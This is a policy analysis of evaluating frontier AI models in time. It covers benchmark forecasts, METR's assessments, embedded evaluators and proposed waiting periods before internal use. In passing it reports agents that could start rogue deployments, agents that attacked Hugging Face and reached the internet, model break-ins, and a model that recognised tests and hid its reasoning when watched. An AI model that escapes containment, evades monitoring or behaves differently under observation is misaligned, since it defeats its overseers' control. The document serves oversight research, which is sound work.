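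Pimpale and colleagues checked the method on 38 existing models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process. For the best models, the root mean square error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Replacing Elo with a general score calculated from the benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but not every frontier model had the necessary benchmark results.

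The researchers then forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems; Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research. The low-elicitation forecasts assumed simple supporting software, and the high-elicitation ones used the best published results. The software made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

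The table compares the forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025, as given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

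The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was also far too low, although the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. Their 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which included the actual date but was too wide to help with planning.

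Cybench and RE-Bench are closer to dangerous abilities than SWE-bench Verified, so these errors were in the worse direction for safety. One likely cause is that the curves extrapolated from earlier elicitation efforts as well as earlier models. Pimpale and colleagues noted that others had made little effort to get high scores on either benchmark. They also warned that almost all their data came from before models learned to reason at length, which might make the forecasts too low.

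Human forecasters did better than the trend method on one benchmark, RE-Bench. Epoch AI's article reviews a survey of 421 forecasters, whose median predictions for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench prediction was almost exactly right, while the other two had errors similar to the trend method's.

The AI Futures Project also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the group had predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Faulty tests may partly explain the gap. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have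 scored only about 84%. The forecast of 87% may therefore have been unreachable without cheating.

Epoch AI, however, doubted that faulty questions had limited scores to around 80%, citing estimates that only 5–10% of them were faulty. OpenAI's audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have raised their scores. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the trend in scores whether a benchmark still measures the intended ability, and have to check this separately.

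Trend forecasts require few resources and can give almost a year's notice. They are good enough for deciding when to start building harder tests and safeguards, since starting too early does little harm. But their errors can be as large as 16 points, so they can't establish that a particular model will be safe.

### Assessing companies on a schedule

Outside assessors can avoid the rush before a release by examining companies at fixed intervals. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge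 or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

This approach lets outsiders examine models that only employees can use and check how those models are monitored. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it much more promising for assessing misalignment than examining a single model at its public release.

A schedule doesn't eliminate the delay, though. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. The companies may have learned the findings sooner, because METR first wrote a private report for each of them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, but only tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. By then, its conclusion about February and March would be more than six months old.

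METR had more editorial freedom than in earlier projects because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Readers know which four companies stayed but can't tell whether another one withdrew. If a company had withdrawn because of bad results, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was.

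Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting details without marking the gaps.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes those conclusions more credible. But the compromises would do the most damage if a company had something serious to hide.

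### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can follow a model's development without waiting for the company to send them a checkpoint. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

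Anthropic can't block METR's publications under this arrangement. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. These terms are better than those for METR's November study, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public, but how much better will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the permitted categories.

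Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. The concern with Accenture, a consulting firm, is its financial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would have more to lose from a critical report than an evaluator with its own funding, though the payment alone doesn't prove bias.

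OpenAI has not gone as far as Anthropic. thezvi argues that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fall short of Altman's promise because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

Embedding evaluators in a company shortens their wait for access but may not shorten the analysis. METR's November study took 11 weeks even with extensive internal data. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, so other outsiders still need enough published evidence to check the conclusions. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike banks, which have to admit their inspectors, AI companies admit evaluators voluntarily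 and largely set the terms.

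## Making deployment wait for results

Faster tests help only if they finish before the company wants to use the model. The alternative is a waiting period, which is a fixed minimum time between a model's training, or its registration for testing, and a given use of it. A waiting period gives slow tests time to finish. It also gives companies less reason to cut tests short, because a company that finishes testing on day 4 of a 60-day wait can't use the model any sooner.

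### What the wait can block

A waiting period can block a model's public release, all of its internal use, or only its use in building the next model.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing only the public release of models. It compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can experiment freely but have to test a compound before pharmacies sell it. The comparison overlooks that an untested model, unlike an untested drug, can help create its successor by writing much of the code. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that people inside a company can misuse a model, that a misaligned model can do harm there, and that a thief can steal a model's weights even if nobody is using it.

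Delaying only the public release, while development and internal use continue, may increase some risks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post by people associated with the AI Futures Project, argues that such a delay widens the gap between the models a company has and those everyone else can study. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. During that time, outsiders had little chance to learn what such a model could do or prepare for it. The post tentatively recommends against delaying release unless companies also slow development and internal use. It concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the risk of catastrophic misuse from models like Mythos quite low. The case for delay is much stronger for a model that might help someone start an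 epidemic.

Blocking internal use addresses dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research gives the examples of a misaligned model starting a rogue deployment inside the company or trying to poison its successor. A narrower rule would let staff use the new model for tasks such as accounting, but not for research on more capable models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this rule a deployment lag if AI researchers can use only models that have reached a certain age, and a freeze if they can use only models below a chosen level of capability.

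Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes limiting internal research to publicly released models. Brinton calculates from METR's study of Anthropic that the company's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on Anthropic's capability index between late February and late September.

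Patel's version usefully lets real use produce evidence during the wait. But it also gives a company a reason to release a model early, since the 90 days don't start until release. That is a bad incentive if the model might be dangerous in public hands.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined possible legislation and several steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One is a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the measure an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

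He wants the law to require much more. He proposes a waiting period for all frontier developers, which would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and which a government agency could extend substantially. It would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Of these measures, only the 14-day rule sets a fixed delay for future models.

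Amodei's main argument for waiting periods is that they slow the process in which models help to build better models. He describes them as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Giving testers time is a separate aim. A 14-day wait slows the loop slightly even if nobody tests the model, but it gives testers useful time only if they have the model and know what to look for.

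### Filing a fingerprint with an auditor

A post that annawang published on 11 November makes a more detailed proposal, which focuses on testing. A developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before anyone could use the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short string computed from the exact weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but even a slight change to them produces a different hash, so the auditor can later check whether a model in use matches the hash on file.

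Suppose the wait is 30 days and a developer files a checkpoint every ten days during a 90-day training run. Staff can start using the day-50 checkpoint on day 80, the day-60 checkpoint on day 90, and the finished model on day 120. The wait doesn't interrupt training, but staff always work with a version that is at least 30 days old.

A legislature would set the length of the wait, starting at ten calendar days and possibly rising to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to bring out.

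The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. If "substantially" meant five points on some index, three successive gains of two points would trigger it. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered would face a penalty, which the post does not specify. Models below an absolute capability floor would be exempt.

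The auditor can make an emergency exception if a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it. The exception allows early use of only that checkpoint, and only for that incident. The body that sets the standards must then confirm or revoke the approval within a fixed time.

annawang considered blocking further training as well, but rejected the idea for two reasons. One is that developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. In the example, a ten-day halt after each of nine checkpoints would double the length of the run, so the developer would probably save only one or two. Because the actual proposal lets training continue, filing more checkpoints costs little and gives staff newer models to use. The other reason is what annawang calls an algorithmic overhang. Researchers would presumably keep finding better methods while training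 was halted, so capabilities could jump when it resumed.

But letting training continue leaves a large gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, and the agent that reached the internet in September was in a training run. Because annawang's rule permits both activities, it would have prevented neither incident. Preventing such incidents requires containment during training and testing.

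### How much a wait slows progress

annawang presents the proposal as one version of an idea from the AI Futures Project, which suggested allowing AI research only with the help of models "trained at least 9 months ago". The nine-month rule is narrower, because it restricts only AI research, while annawang's covers all internal use except safety testing. But it is three times as long as even a 90-day wait. In early December 2026 it would have limited Anthropic's researchers to models trained by early March, such as the first version of Mythos.

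If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, the best model's time horizon is about 1.1 times that of a 14-day-old model, 1.7 times that of a 90-day-old model, and 4.8 times that of a nine-month-old model. A 14-day wait would therefore leave researchers using a model only slightly behind the best one, while a nine-month wait would leave them more than two doublings behind. This comparison is rough because a long wait would also slow the trend.

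Forecasters have estimated the delays that shorter waits would cause in reaching important milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days.

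| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delay can exceed the wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. It remains fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) gives a delay of 84 days. It assumes that six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic can't control, that each requires a 14-day wait, and that no progress happens during the waits.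 Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that, which suggests how much continued research shortens the delay.

These estimates aren't independent, because Lifland used the same model of AI progress, from the AI Futures Project, as Gould and Bostock. Lifland also describes his figures as highly uncertain. But even if the true delays were twice as long, a 60-day wait would fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down could provide. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities even less, by two or three days in Lifland's median estimate, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

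Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Another option is to cap the share of computing that a company spends on making models more capable. elifland and romeo consider such caps about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

### Which results fit into the wait

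A short wait can still be worthwhile if an important test finishes during it. Fourteen days is enough for benchmarks and many tests of specific skills, but not for the 20 business days that independent evaluators often need under AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio uses. The sessions in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, so a similar trial would just fit into 60 days if the organisers had already recruited everyone. Ninety days would also leave about a month to analyse the results.

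For rare failures, the number of tests matters more than the number of days. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks, and testers run 1,000 tasks a day. They would have a 13% chance of seeing the harm within 14 days and a 59% chance within 90. If they used more computing power to run 10,000 tasks a day, they would have a 75% chance within 14 days.

Some problems show up only when people rely on a model for real work. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's misbehaviour only because staff were using it. A ban on internal use removes this source of evidence, though testers can partly replace it by replaying old tasks. Public use under Patel's rule would produce more evidence, but even 90 days might not be enough to find a problem. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to discover the earliest of its models' break-ins.

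More time also doesn't help much if the model recognises the tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Testers who repeated the same tests for another month would learn little more about how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

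Finally, the developer might not use the time for testing. It could file a hash, leave the model alone for 60 days and then deploy it with no new evidence. It might also give outside testers access only in the last week, and they would be as rushed as SecureBio was with Astra. A rule meant to produce results therefore has to specify when testers get the model as well as when the wait ends.

A rule that sets a fixed waiting period also has to specify what happens if the results are bad, because the period ends whatever the tests find. annawang notes that a rule could require a condition instead of a number of days. OpenAI, for example, requires safety reviews before internal use and release. But a review has no minimum length, so a company in a hurry can rush it. The best rule would probably let the company use the model only after both a minimum time and a satisfactory review.

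### Rivals, exemptions and checking

The most obvious objection to waiting is competition. Rodriguez argues that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Global News took the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

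Häggström's reply is persuasive only to someone who shares his estimate of the danger. For everyone else, a law that applies to every frontier developer would weaken the objection, at least as it concerns competitors in the same country. A rule about research use also costs a company less immediate revenue than a delayed release, because the company can still sell the model. But such a rule slows work on the company's next model, and a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A wait of two or three months is easier to defend on competitive grounds but achieves less.

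Exemptions are harder to get right. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule, but the same project can improve both safety and capability. For example, OpenAI fixed a safety problem by training its long-running model to remember instructions better, which presumably also made the model more useful. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could decide instead. annawang's rule avoids much of the problem by allowing only safety testing, which is easier to recognise than safety research, but it would also prevent safety researchers from using the new model for anything else.

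Outsiders also have few ways to check that a company is waiting. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. The company had already told investors about the delay in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But it says the essay doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model. METR's embedded evaluators could perhaps check such a log.

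A hash shows that a particular set of weights existed by a certain date, but not which model did a piece of work. New cryptographic methods could eventually help with that. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a specific model generated a specific reply. In a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs is the computationally demanding part, with an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with running the model normally.

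At that rate, proving every request would be impractical, but proving a random one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to the computing used. If a company had broken the rule in 3,000 of its logged requests, an auditor who checked one in 1,000 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the company could leave the forbidden requests out of the log. FlashProve can show which model produced a reply the auditor knows about, but it can't rule out unlogged use of a model. An auditor would still need independent records of what the company's computers were doing.

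### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly concern what a developer must do before release. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, among other duties. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the code describes at least 20 business days of evaluation as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is about four weeks, which would fit easily into Amodei's proposed legal waiting period but not into Anthropic's 14 days or annawang's initial ten.

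According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they publicly deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The report has to cover catastrophic risk assessments, evaluations and the involvement of third-party evaluators. New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. Developers therefore have to finish the evaluations they report by the release date, but a few days of testing can be enough, and the requirement doesn't stop their own staff from using the model before the evaluations are finished.

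The federal framework for government access, with its maximum of 30 days before release, is less predictable. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a group led by the National Security Agency was developing the framework under Executive Order 14409, and that the White House intended to keep it secret. Meanwhile, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds and time limits. Without them, a developer can't plan slow tests around a review because it doesn't know whether its model will face one or how long it will last.
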